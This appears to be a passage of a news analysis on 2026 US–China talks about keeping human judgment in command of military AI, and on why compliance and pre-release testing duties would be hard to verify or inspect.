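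Bessent said in early November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command." By Bessent's account, when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer version from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

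The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Foreign inspectors would be of little help, since they could hardly confirm that a human had made a military decision without watching a command centre at work, and no armed force is likely to allow that.

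Neither the results that the two governments have described nor the agenda that Bessent outlined includes inspection. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave November 27 as the date of the next round, with Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng leading the process. It is unclear whether that round took place as planned. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future." Lee and Hedlin also expect that binding agreements each side can verify will take a long time.

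Trump's politics may also affect the choice of inspectors, since VOA reports that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That objection would clearly apply to an international inspectorate, but it might not apply to a bilateral exchange of inspectors. A bilateral exchange, however, would require Washington to accept Chinese officials in the buildings where American companies use advanced chips, while it is trying to keep its lead over China and limit Chinese access to those chips. The Shenzhen summit took place during a scandal over alleged Chinese spying that had led the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading AI chip maker, to resign. Bessent said that the two leaders did not discuss the scandal.

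Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the US–China AI dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system. If the two governments agreed on such duties, each would want to know whether the other's companies were carrying them out. This would be harder to check than a chip count, because most of the evidence would be on the companies' own computers.
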